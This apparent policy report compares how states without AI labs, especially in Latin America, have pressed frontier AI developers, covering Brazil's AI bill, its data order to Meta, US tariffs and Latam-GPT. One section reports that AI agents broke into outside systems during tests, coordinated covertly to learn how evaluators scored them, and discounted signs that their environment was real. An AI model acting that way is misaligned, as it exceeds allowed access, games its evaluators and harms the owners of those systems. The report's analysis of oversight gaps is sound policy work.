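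## Latin American AI initiatives

Latin American governments have previously demanded a lot from the makers of dangerous technology. After they signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967, the five recognised nuclear powers promised never to use nuclear weapons against its members. In Belén in 2023, governments in the region called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. But in four regional declarations on AI since then, they have asked almost nothing of frontier developers. As in Africa, national regulators have had more effect on companies than these declarations, though Brazil has learned that confronting American companies can have serious consequences.

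### From Santiago to Santo Domingo

About 20 governments adopted the first declaration in Santiago, Chile, in October 2023. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, supported the meeting along with CAF, the region's development bank. The governments endorsed ethical principles and created a working group to prepare a regional council on AI.

| Declaration | Governments | Main commitments |
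|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | About 20 | Ethical principles; a working group |
| Cartagena de Indias, August 2024 | 17, without Mexico | Share knowledge; coordinate positions in international forums |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | Not listed in the text | First roadmap, for 2024–2025; annual summits |
| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | More than 20 | Second roadmap, for 2026–2027; a group of disinformation specialists |

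The *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance, the construction of AI ecosystems* (2026) would be the most useful text to a coalition. According to the OECD's summary, its signatories promised to coordinate their positions in international AI forums, and they want global rules to take account of the region's gaps in data, talent and regulatory capacity. The summary includes no common position on model safety.

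Two months later, ministers in Montevideo approved a roadmap covering regulation, work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. The *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) also established an annual ministerial summit, but the next one took place 20 months later, in Santo Domingo. Governments there approved a second roadmap covering the same five areas, again promised annual summits and made the working group permanent, but the regional council does not appear to exist.

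Governments have 12 months to carry out the new roadmap, according to the OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). They plan a regional group of disinformation specialists, a playbook for responding quickly to incidents, an online course and a standard for data infrastructure. The work on disinformation is the most relevant to frontier models, which make convincing falsehoods easy to produce. But a playbook of this kind helps governments react after false material has spread, and includes no request that developers make their models harder to misuse.

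None of the four declarations appears to include a clause on frontier developers or on severe risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Ministers in Montevideo did recognise "current and potential risks" at every stage of an AI system's life cycle. Those stages include training, so a later roadmap could cite this wording to support a request about how companies build models.

Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, suggests judging the process by how many countries turn their commitments into policy, not by how many documents they produce (*Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, SciDev.Net, 2026). So far, countries have produced documents faster than they have passed laws.

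Mexico, Venezuela, Bolivia and El Salvador did not sign the Cartagena declaration. Mexico's absence matters most because it has the region's second-largest economy and about 130 million people. However, Mexico did help negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven non-member states in those negotiations were Latin American: Mexico, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay. Brazil took no part. The region's two largest economies have therefore put their effort into different agreements, which makes a joint demand on developers less likely.

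### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil has more than 210 million people, so an AI law there would matter more to developers than one anywhere else in the region. In December 2024, the Brazilian Senate passed PL 2338/2023, a general AI bill that would put duties directly on companies that develop general-purpose AI.

Under the Senate's text, a developer would first assess how risky its system is, including whether it carries systemic risk, which the bill defines by significant effects on fundamental rights. Before selling a system with systemic risk, the developer would have to:

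- describe the model and publish a summary of its training data
- document the tests it ran to find and manage foreseeable risks
- record the risks that it could not remove
- use only data that it had collected and processed lawfully

These duties resemble the European Union's but are less demanding. The bill does not require outside testers or set a computation threshold, and it leaves regulators to work out many details. A developer that follows the European Code of Practice would already have most of the documents, so complying in Brazil would take little extra work and probably would not change its models.

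The bill would still let Brazilian officials fine a company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but officials could also suspend a system, and the company would then lose its Brazilian customers. The bill would also bring Brazil close to matching the European Union's binding requirement that developers evaluate their models.

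Brazil's AI bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies on 5 November 2026, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). In June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the deputy responsible for the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The agreement matters because if the deputies amend the bill, it returns to the Senate, which can reject their changes and send its own version to Brazil's president.

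In July, Congress put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). By then, the Chamber was considering the bill together with 37 related proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Copyright is probably one of the hardest questions to settle. Caldero reports that the bill would make AI developers pay rights holders. That could cost a developer far more than documenting its tests, so a dispute about money is partly delaying the safety duties. The bill will not lapse when the new Congress takes office in February 2027, because bills from the Senate remain pending in the Chamber.

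### Chile's bill and Peru's regulation

The Chilean government introduced its own AI bill in May 2024. According to the OECD's entry on the *Bill Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the bill sorts AI systems by risk and aims to align Chile with global standards. It would ban the most dangerous uses and set conditions for high-risk ones, but companies would classify their own systems. The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. It was still a bill in May 2026 and does not appear to have become law since.

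Peru has gone further. Its Congress passed a short law promoting AI in 2023, and the government issued detailed rules in September 2025, which took effect in January 2026. The rules prohibit some uses, such as using deception to manipulate people's decisions. They require human supervision of high-risk uses and notice to the people affected. Organisations have one to four years to comply, depending on their sector.

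Peru's rules are binding, which is unusual. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. But the rules mainly affect organisations that use AI in Peru, and they do not set fines of their own. A hospital in Lima may have to tell patients that it uses a model to help with diagnosis, but the company that trained the model would have little reason to change its practices.

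### Brazil's order to Meta over training data

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, changed how Meta trained its models without needing an AI law. In June 2024 Meta adopted a new privacy policy that let it train generative AI on Brazilians' public posts, photographs and captions. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop at once. The authority said Meta had not explained the change clearly, had made it too hard for people to object, and had not protected children's data properly.

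The ANPD set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000 at the time, which Meta earned worldwide in less than two seconds. Meta still complied, and in mid-July it also switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil while it negotiated. It had more to lose from a long dispute, because Facebook alone had about 102 million active users in Brazil and Meta was preparing to launch its AI assistant there.

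The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August 2024 after Meta accepted a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, then wait 30 days before using their data. It promised a simpler objection form that people without an account could also use. It also agreed not to train on data from the accounts of under-18s until the ANPD finished its investigation. Meta AI launched in Brazil that October.

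The ANPD deserves most of the credit for these terms, since Meta negotiated them with the authority and applied them in Brazil. European regulators helped indirectly. Meta had paused a similar plan in the European Union in June at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator, and that pause made it harder for the company to justify giving Brazilians less protection.

The ANPD's exclusion of Brazilian teenagers' posts from Meta's training data is one of the few cases in which a state without a frontier developer influenced how a company builds its models, not just how people use them. Training data goes into a model before release, so the exclusion affects the version that everyone uses. The effect was small, however, because Meta could still train on the public posts of adults who did not object. The ANPD was protecting privacy, not reducing dangerous abilities. To order a company to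 remove material on making pathogens from its training data, it would need a different legal basis and specialists who knew what to look for.

The ANPD had less success with its 2026 orders over Grok than with its 2024 action against Meta. Meta had a reason to settle quickly because the ANPD had stopped it from doing something it badly wanted to resume.

### Chatbots that identify themselves in Chile

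Chile's consumer agency, SERNAC, recommended that businesses tell customers when they were talking to a machine, and commercial chatbots began to identify themselves as AI as a result. SERNAC had already said in a 2022 circular that Chile's consumer protection law applied to companies' AI systems, so a business that ignored the recommendation could expect legal trouble later.

The sequence suggests that SERNAC had some influence, but doesn't prove it. Suppliers that also sold chatbots in Europe had another reason to add a label, because the EU's AI Act requires one. The label was also about as easy to adopt as a safety measure can be, since a bank can add one sentence to its chatbot's greeting without help from the developer of the underlying model. A recommendation would probably not persuade a developer to delay a release for three months of testing.

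### The American investigation and tariffs

Brazil's confrontations with technology companies have also brought it into conflict with the United States. In June 2025 its Supreme Court voted to make social media companies liable for some illegal content that their users post. On 9 July President Trump threatened Brazil with a 50% tariff. Public Citizen's *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043* lists his three stated reasons: the rulings on platforms, an alleged trade deficit, and the prosecution of his ally, former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro, over an alleged coup attempt.

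Six days later the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into Brazil's trade practices. USTR (2025) listed "attacks on American social media companies" first among the investigation's targets. The US Supreme Court struck down the 50% tariff in February 2026, ruling that the president could not impose it under emergency powers, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026). The investigation gave the administration another legal basis for tariffs, and on 15 July 2026 USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods, which took effect a week later.

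Digital regulation was only part of the case against Brazil. Investigators also objected to its ethanol tariffs, illegal deforestation, preferential tariffs for India and Mexico, and weak anti-corruption enforcement and intellectual property protection, according to Covington's *Results of US Section 301 Investigation into Brazil* (2026). The digital complaints concerned Pix, the central bank's free instant payment system, and court orders to social media companies. GHY's *USTR Finds Brazil Trade Practices Actionable Under Section 301* (2026) mentions secret orders to remove content, suspensions of accounts belonging to US residents, and the shutdown of a platform, evidently X in 2024.

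GHY's summary does not mention the AI bill, the order to Meta over training data or the Grok case, so the tariffs are weak evidence that the United States would punish a government for requiring safety tests. They are better evidence of how it might do so, since Brazilian manufacturers uninvolved in the dispute faced higher tariffs after their government offended American technology companies. A government considering an AI rule has to expect complaints from its own exporters as well as from the developer.

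The US government also limited the damage to American consumers. Its June proposal exempted more than 1,600 categories of goods, including petroleum, coffee, beef, orange juice and civil aircraft, Covington reports. Many of these are among Brazil's main exports to the US, so the tariff was less severe than its rate suggests.

Brazil did not give in publicly, saying there was "no justification for unilateral measures", according to South China Morning Post's *Rubio says 25% US tariffs on some Brazilian goods price for Lula's* (2026). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva also used the dispute against his main opponent in the October election, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son. Covington describes how Lula presented the senator's dealings with Washington as harmful to Brazil. Foreign pressure can thus make a rule easier for a politician to defend.

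Other governments in the region have been more accommodating. Argentina and Guatemala, which had both signed the Cartagena declaration, promised not to discriminate against American digital services in trade frameworks that the White House announced in November 2025. A safety test that applied equally to every developer should not count as discrimination, but Washington could argue that it singled out American firms because the only companies at the frontier are American and Chinese.

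Argentina would also risk losing investment if it joined Brazil in threatening to restrict OpenAI's models. In October 2025, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced plans for a data centre in Argentina that could cost up to $25 billion.

### Congress after the tariffs

Brazil's Congress has kept regulating technology companies since the first tariff threat. In August 2025 it passed a law to protect children online, which took effect in March 2026. In June 2026 a committee of the Chamber approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill would give people human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination.

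The most important vote came on 3 December 2026, when the Chamber passed a bill on large digital platforms, PL 4675/2025, by 311 votes to 160. *Câmara aprova projeto que amplia poder estatal sobre big techs* (Abrão, 2026) reports that opposition parties, some centrist parties and the technology companies had resisted the bill. The Chamber had postponed the vote again on 24 November (Altoé, 2026, *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*). The bill now goes to the Senate.

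The bill would create a digital markets unit inside Cade, Brazil's competition authority. Cade could impose special duties on companies it designates as systemically important. A company would qualify only if its group's yearly revenue exceeded 50 billion reais worldwide (about $9 billion) or 5 billion in Brazil. It would also have to meet tests of market power, such as control over data and over other businesses' access to customers. Lopes (2026), in *Câmara vota PL das Big Techs; entenda o que pode mudar*, reported before the vote that meeting four of six tests would be enough, while Abrão writes that a company must meet all six.

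Cade could require a designated company to open its systems to rivals, let people move their data, and stop favouring its own products. Deputies rejected an amendment that would have given Congress the final say on designations, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. They also refused to make Cade convict a company of an offence before acting.

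None of this is a safety rule for AI. Martins (2026) notes in *Câmara aprova regras de concorrência para big techs* that the bill does not cover content moderation either. Lopes names Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft as possible targets. Anthropic probably has enough revenue to qualify, but it does not control an app store or a marketplace. Cade might tell Google to let Android users choose an assistant other than Gemini. That would affect which models reach Brazilians, but not how carefully anyone tests them.

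Cade has already had some success of this kind. In January 2026 it ordered Meta to suspend a policy that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Brazil was a large enough market that Meta exempted Brazilian phone numbers within days, but Meta continued to apply the policy in most other countries.

American pressure did not stop Brazil's Chamber from voting to regulate the largest technology companies. *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) described that pressure as growing two days before the bill passed. The pressure may have contributed to the delays and could still influence the Senate. The AI bill has stalled more because of Brazil's own politics, namely the unfinished report, the lack of agreement between the two houses, and the election.

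### Latam-GPT

Some governments and researchers in the region prefer to build their own models rather than try to influence foreign developers. The best-known joint project, led by Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), is the language model Latam-GPT. CENIA presented the first version in February 2026, after universities, libraries and other institutions across the region contributed texts. The model is intended to cover Latin American history, law and culture more fully than American or Chinese models do.

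Latam-GPT had cost about $550,000 by its launch, much of it from CAF. A frontier developer spends far more on a single model. The team reportedly saved money by adapting Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, instead of training one from scratch. Latam-GPT is cheap and useful for research, but it depends on Meta's earlier work and is well behind the frontier. Brazil has larger ambitions, and its 2024 national AI plan promised 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over several years for computing, training and research.

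Supporters of regional models often speak of sovereignty. In Montevideo in 2024, ministers wanted their roadmap to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty". Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning in Uruguay, pointed out to SciDev.Net that the Santo Domingo agreement does not use the word.

A regional model can reduce dependence in some areas. A ministry that runs Latam-GPT on its own computers keeps access to it when Washington restricts exports, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. But running its own model does not protect the country against attackers who use American or Chinese models.

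Building models can also make it easier to influence foreign developers, because it trains people who understand how models work. The engineers behind Latam-GPT could test whether frontier models refuse dangerous requests in Spanish, Portuguese, Quechua and Guaraní. They could give the results to the ANPD and SERNAC, which have legal powers but few such specialists. The OECD's summary lists no such testing project among the outputs that governments promised in Santo Domingo.

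## What the cases share and where frontier AI differs

In nearly all of the ten cases below, at least one producer changed something, though seldom very much.

| Case | What the coalition asked for | What moved the producer | What the producer changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Total bans | Stigma, then lost sales | Most trade in mines stopped; Textron ended cluster bomb production | Partly; wartime need brought both weapons back |
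| Nuclear weapons | A promise not to attack Latin America; later, disarmament | Mutual interest, with some stigma | Five powers made the promise; none disarmed | The promise has |
| Court cases | An end to atmospheric tests; duties on disarmament and climate | Legal precedent, among other pressures | France moved its tests underground | Yes |
| Toxic waste | An end to dumping in Africa | Stigma and trade talks | Europe banned the exports | In law; illegal shipments continue |
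| Modified crops | Consent before import | Market access, mostly to rich buyers | Monsanto shelved its modified wheat | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | A binding treaty | Stigma, on one company | Google renounced weapons work | No, under seven years |
| Grok | No sexual images of real people | Market access and stigma | xAI added filters and limits | Yes, but the filters leak |
| European Union | Testing and reduction of systemic risks | Market access | Most leading American developers signed the Code; xAI published a safety framework | Too early to say |
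| African AI initiatives | Investment, technology and source code | Nothing so far | No frontier developer changed its models | – |
| Latin American AI initiatives | Little regionally; Brazil restricted training data | Market access | Meta left out Brazilian teenagers' posts | Only promised until an investigation ends |

Most of these changes required the producer to give up little at the time. France was already preparing to test underground, and xAI could refuse to make one kind of picture and still sell everything else. The main exception is Monsanto, which gave up a wheat it had already developed. Several changes ended once the old conduct became attractive again. Google dropped its pledge as military AI grew into a large business, and Russia's neighbours wanted to use mines again after the invasion of Ukraine.

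Ten cases cannot establish a general rule, and these are among the best-known attempts. The table omits campaigns that failed early and left no treaty or court file, so it probably makes coalitions look more successful than they are. It is more useful for ruling out explanations, because a condition that was present as often in the failures as in the successes probably did not determine the outcome.

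### Visible victims

Victims get a subject onto the agenda quickly, but they do not determine what a producer will give up. Injured children helped the landmine campaign, and women who recognised themselves in Grok's pictures gave regulators their evidence. Survivors of nuclear tests have campaigned for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it. The nuclear powers did promise not to use nuclear weapons against Latin America, although nobody there had suffered such an attack, and Japanese millers refused genetically modified wheat that had harmed no one.

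They also influence which AI risks governments deal with first. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions on AI uses, abilities or outcomes in the laws, guidance and bills of twenty jurisdictions. Most of the binding ones concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights. Only one prohibition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks. National security law, which the researchers did not examine, may contain some rules on these dangers. Even so, legislators have mostly acted where people had already been hurt and an older law banned the conduct.

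### A cheap substitute

Producers gave up a technology most readily when they had another way to get the same result. Of the five conditions, this one best separates the successes from the failures. Armies that renounced anti-personnel mines kept their anti-vehicle mines. Monsanto could promise not to sell sterile seeds because patents and contracts already stopped many farmers from replanting. Nuclear powers see no substitute for their weapons and have refused every request to disarm. A remote-controlled drone can replace an autonomous one only until the enemy jams the radio link, and the military powers have also refused to give up autonomous drones.

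Whether a frontier AI developer has an alternative depends on what it is asked to give up. It has no substitute for building more capable models, because it sells capability. It does have alternatives to selling a dangerous ability to everyone, and Anthropic chose one in 2026 without any coalition asking. It considered Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, too unsafe to release to the public. It gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could secure their own systems, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

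Britain's AI Security Institute also received access, and the European Union got an offer after talks. Most other governments and central banks did not get access. Restricted release kept the model away from criminals for a while, but it also left much of the world waiting for American firms to find the flaws in software it uses every day. A coalition that favours such releases should therefore request access for its own defenders in the same negotiation.

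### Something the producer needs

The United States wanted Soviet missiles kept out of Latin America, and Meta wanted to launch its AI assistant in Brazil. In both cases the other side could offer or withhold something valuable, whereas the members of the nuclear ban treaty had nothing comparable to offer.

Frontier developers need customers, but their users are spread across the world much more evenly than their revenue. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom just over 100 million pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Southern's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's data, reports that ChatGPT's growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia. India has more weekly users than any other country, but OpenAI's managing director there said it is hard to turn them into subscribers (EconoTimes' *OpenAI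 Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026)).

There is a similar gap at Anthropic, which said in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use was outside the United States. Yet only about a third of that year's revenue came from abroad, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a report on the company's stock market filing. Subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of revenue, so a block on the consumer chatbot would cost the company much less than one would expect from the number of users.

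No frontier developer appears to publish its revenue from Africa or Latin America, so it has to be estimated. One way is to divide Anthropic's foreign revenue in proportion to the size of each economy, leaving out China, where the company does not sell its models. The European Union would then account for about 10% of Anthropic's total revenue, Latin America for 3.5% and Africa for 1.5%. The figures for the two poorer regions are probably too high, because people and companies there have less to spend on AI.

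The table applies these shares to yearly revenue of $14 billion, Anthropic's rate in early 2026, and counts half of any lost revenue as lost profit. As in the hypothetical case at the start, the threatened exclusion has an even chance of going ahead and independent testing costs $400 million a year.

| Who demands the test | Revenue at stake ($m) | Profit at stake, L ($m) | Expected loss, p × L ($m) | The company |
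|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 210 | 105 | 53 | refuses |
| Latin America | 490 | 245 | 122 | refuses |
| Africa and Latin America | 700 | 350 | 175 | refuses |
| European Union | 1,400 | 700 | 350 | refuses |
| All three | 2,100 | 1,050 | 525 | complies |

If revenue doubled and nothing else changed, the Union could obtain the test alone, but Africa and Latin America together still could not. The table also overstates both regions' leverage because it assumes that each negotiates as a single bloc, which neither has done on AI. They could still obtain something cheaper, such as safety tests in a dozen more languages. If those tests cost $20 million a year, the expected loss from Africa alone would be more than twice that.

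According to Anthropic's filing, about 47% of its 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google. These companies have staff, data centres and other businesses in many countries where Anthropic has none, so a regulator in Brazil or South Africa could also impose its condition on the reseller. The reseller would have more to lose than Anthropic, but it would also have more influence in Washington.

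Developers also need capital, but most coalitions have little control over it. At a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, argued that private investors no longer have much influence on the leading AI companies, which are moving towards stock market listings and can replace any money a worried investor withdraws (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). Divestment from nuclear weapon makers had little effect for a similar reason.

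### A large market or a powerful ally

Small states usually had help from a larger power. African governments got their waste ban from the European Community, and Textron's Saudi orders ended after the United States suspended the transfers. Brazil's order to Meta is the best counterexample, because one middle-sized market affected what went into a model. But Brazil's demand was easy to meet, and European regulators had just made a similar one.

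For states without AI labs, the obvious allies on frontier AI are the European Union, which has the legal powers, and the United States, which has the developers. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a frontier model almost overnight. At that month's G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition against AI risks, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

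American leadership would solve the problem of enforcing norms against American companies. The other members would then depend on Washington's priorities, which in 2026 included making an AI company drop its limits on autonomous weapons. The coalition would also have no leverage over Chinese developers unless China joined or wanted something from its members.

### Conduct that outsiders can check

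New Zealand could measure French fallout on its own soil, and reporters could test Grok on their phones. Such checks make it harder for a producer to break its promise without being noticed. Inspectors in Lagos, however, could not test the televisions packed inside vans, and broken equipment kept arriving.

Outsiders can easily see which requests a frontier model refuses. Only specialists can determine whether it gives real help with making a pathogen, and only the developer sees what happened during training and internal tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has such specialists, but it tests only the models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate. "Human uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, appear in only two of the documents that Schwab and colleagues mapped.

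Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that because the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about their models, a trusted third country could gain influence by certifying or auditing them. Tran suggests South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical skills and ties to both superpowers. The theory explains why verification might give a middle power more influence than its market does. But both superpowers would have to want a broker, and neither appears to have invited a third country to inspect its developers.

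### Models that broke into outside systems

The incidents of summer 2026 show how little of a developer's conduct outsiders can see. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluators were scoring them.

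By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The AI Security Institute also recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten of its own evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

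All of this happened during testing, so a state could not have prevented it by keeping the product out. Governments mostly learned of the break-ins from those who ran the tests. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the European Union has a binding requirement for model developers to report serious AI incidents, and none has a binding requirement to report near misses.

States without AI labs can use existing laws in such cases. Most countries punish unauthorised access to computers, and their courts can usually hear a case when the victim's machine is on their territory. A hospital in Nairobi or Lyon could complain to its own police without waiting for an AI law. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, since no employee told the agents to break in, but a civil claim for negligence might succeed. The Kenyan cases against Meta suggest that even settling which court may hear such a claim could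 take years.

### Unsold models and published weights

Market access gives states leverage through sales, but some of the most serious risks arise without a sale. Someone may steal the weights before release, or a model may evade its developer's control during training. A company may also keep its strongest model for its own research because it is too dangerous or too valuable to sell. L in the inequality is then zero for that model, because no foreign customer is paying for it.

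A government can still use the products that the company does sell as leverage. It could make permission to sell one model depend on how the developer tests and guards all its models, including unreleased ones. The European Union's rules go some way towards this, but lawyers doubt that they cover research and testing before release. A short provision in a new law could settle the point. This approach would be less effective if developers earned most of their money from what their internal models discover, such as drugs or materials, rather than from selling access to the models.

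Published weights raise the opposite problem, because a ban after release does little harm to the developer. Regulators can still reach the companies that host open-weight models for paying customers, and this matters because running a frontier-sized model requires expensive computers. A criminal group or foreign army with its own machines would be unaffected. In addition, most leading open-weight developers are in China, where the coalitions in this comparison have had the least success.

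### What twenty jurisdictions have adopted

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence of what non-producers have done in their own law about these gaps. They searched for rules relevant to general-purpose AI in the European Union and nineteen states and territories, including Kenya, Peru, Japan and Taiwan. By 30 July 2026 they had found 101 documents, including statutes, guidelines, strategies and bills. From these they extracted 382 provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents.

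The team also recorded 205 searches that found nothing, so readers can tell a missing rule from one that nobody looked for. Language models proposed many of the classifications, and researchers checked each against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The European Union has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while half of the jurisdictions have none. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding, and 90 of the 136 allow or require the organisation that runs the system to do the evaluation itself.

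The paper is inconsistent on its most important finding. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the European Union imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed results also count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as a binding duty on developers. The abstract may omit Article 30 because the article mainly requires companies to make an effort to have high-impact systems certified. The European Union therefore has the only clear duty of this kind, and South Korea has a weaker one.

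South Korea also requires developers to assess and manage the risks of models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and meet two further conditions. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a developer can fall under the heavier European rules but outside the Korean ones. If South Korea and the EU want to act together, a sensible first step would be to agree on which models to cover.

The 22% figure describes the mix of documents a government has issued, so it would fall if Singapore published another voluntary guideline, even though its laws would be no weaker. The sample is not representative, and the researchers excluded defence, national security and voluntary promises by companies. They also based their categories partly on the European AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They studied texts, which can mislead about how guidance works in practice. A Japanese expert told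 them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues argue that each country could fix this without waiting for an international agreement. That is plausible for Britain or Japan, which already have skilled evaluators who lack authority. A new legal power would achieve less in Kenya or Nigeria, where evaluators are scarce and a developer would lose less by leaving.

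### Leicht's case against influence from outside

Leicht argues that safety advocates in middle powers should stop trying to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. In his view, foreign market rules work best when few politicians are watching. Mid-level officials agree on the details, companies build compliance departments, and by the time opposition forms, the law is hard to remove. He thinks this may explain the success of Europe's data protection law. He argues that this approach cannot work for AI, because AI is now politically prominent and Washington watches closely who regulates its companies. He expects even less from UN declarations on red lines, since he believes no American government will let other countries decide what it does about AI.

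He also thinks the attempt does harm. Opponents of regulation in the United States can dismiss a safety rule as "European-style", which weakens the people campaigning for it there. Governments elsewhere lose patience with advocates who want them to use their limited influence on a global mission. Leicht would rather those advocates worked on defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, on the loss of jobs and tax revenue to American companies, and on preventing AI from setting off wars.

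Several of the cases support Leicht. Twelve years of talks produced no limit on autonomous weapons, and Brazilian exporters paid tariffs partly because of a dispute over social media. But his claim about political attention does not apply to stigma, which depends on attention. The landmine campaign succeeded by making an obscure weapon famous, and xAI restricted Grok while politicians in several countries were denouncing it. Leicht gives good reasons to think quiet rule-making has become harder, but it is only one way to influence a foreign company.

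Most non-producers have already made the shift Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues found 90 prohibitions on particular uses of AI and only 24 on what a system can do. They conclude that these governments concentrate on the use of AI in public offices, banks and online platforms. Better defences would help against hackers, but they offer much less protection against a model that its developer cannot control. Leicht would answer that middle powers cannot prevent such a loss of control, so they should put their effort where it has some effect.

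The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether modest requests to developers are worth the diplomatic strain. Leicht concedes that the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice is effective. The Commission's expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could test his prediction that developers will turn to Washington once the rules become a burden. He would be wrong about the most important case if the Commission ordered either company to make a costly change and the company made it worldwide.

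### Arguments for a middle-power coalition

Supporters of a coalition mostly accept that one country can do little alone. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, a policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". According to BetaKit, which attended under rules that kept speakers anonymous, the adviser concluded from this that Canada needs partners, which is the opposite of Leicht's conclusion. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who oversees the International AI Safety Report, told the same meeting that Canada and its allies could keep a key role in shaping a safer course.

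Another speaker, who had recently visited California, said that many people working on frontier models wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. This second-hand, anonymous account is weak evidence of what most employees think. But Google's staff did more than any foreign government to end the company's work on Project Maven, and a coalition with allies inside AI companies would learn more about what to ask for.

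Chatham House describes a choice between alignment, in which a government offers data, energy or favourable treatment to one superpower's companies in return for access, and coordination, in which it negotiates as part of a group. Alignment brings real benefits to some countries but does not guarantee them the best models in a crisis. A group can appeal to developers' own interest in keeping their customers' trust and in having a digital economy that does not collapse after a cyberattack. Its influence depends on these shared interests rather than on threats. The offers of Mythos and a similar OpenAI model to European institutions suggest that this approach can work for access, but it has not yet changed how any developer trains its models.

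Others want the coalition to limit its aims. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) suggests focusing for two years on a few subjects where progress is realistic. It lists red lines for certain abilities and uses, guidelines on transparency, and a standard way to report incidents. Incident reporting is the most promising place to begin because it requires little of developers and produces evidence for later demands. Red lines would be harder because a developer would have to accept a limit on the product itself.

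Ministers from smaller states were similarly cautious in New Delhi. Digital Watch's summary of the panel reports that Josephine Teo of Singapore accepted that small countries cannot dictate rules for AI built elsewhere, but said they can help turn research into usable standards, much as aviation authorities set the distance between aircraft on a runway after long testing. Gobind Singh Deo of Malaysia added that standards have no effect without an agency able to enforce them. His government helped set up an AI safety network for South-East Asia in 2025, but it has no such agency.

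Little of this contradicts Leicht directly. He and the coalition's supporters could agree on better incident reporting and joint defence against cyberattacks. They disagree over whether states without AI labs should also make demands about how AI is developed. But the more cautious supporters demand so little on development that the two sides are closer than their language suggests.

### Chip supply chains as leverage

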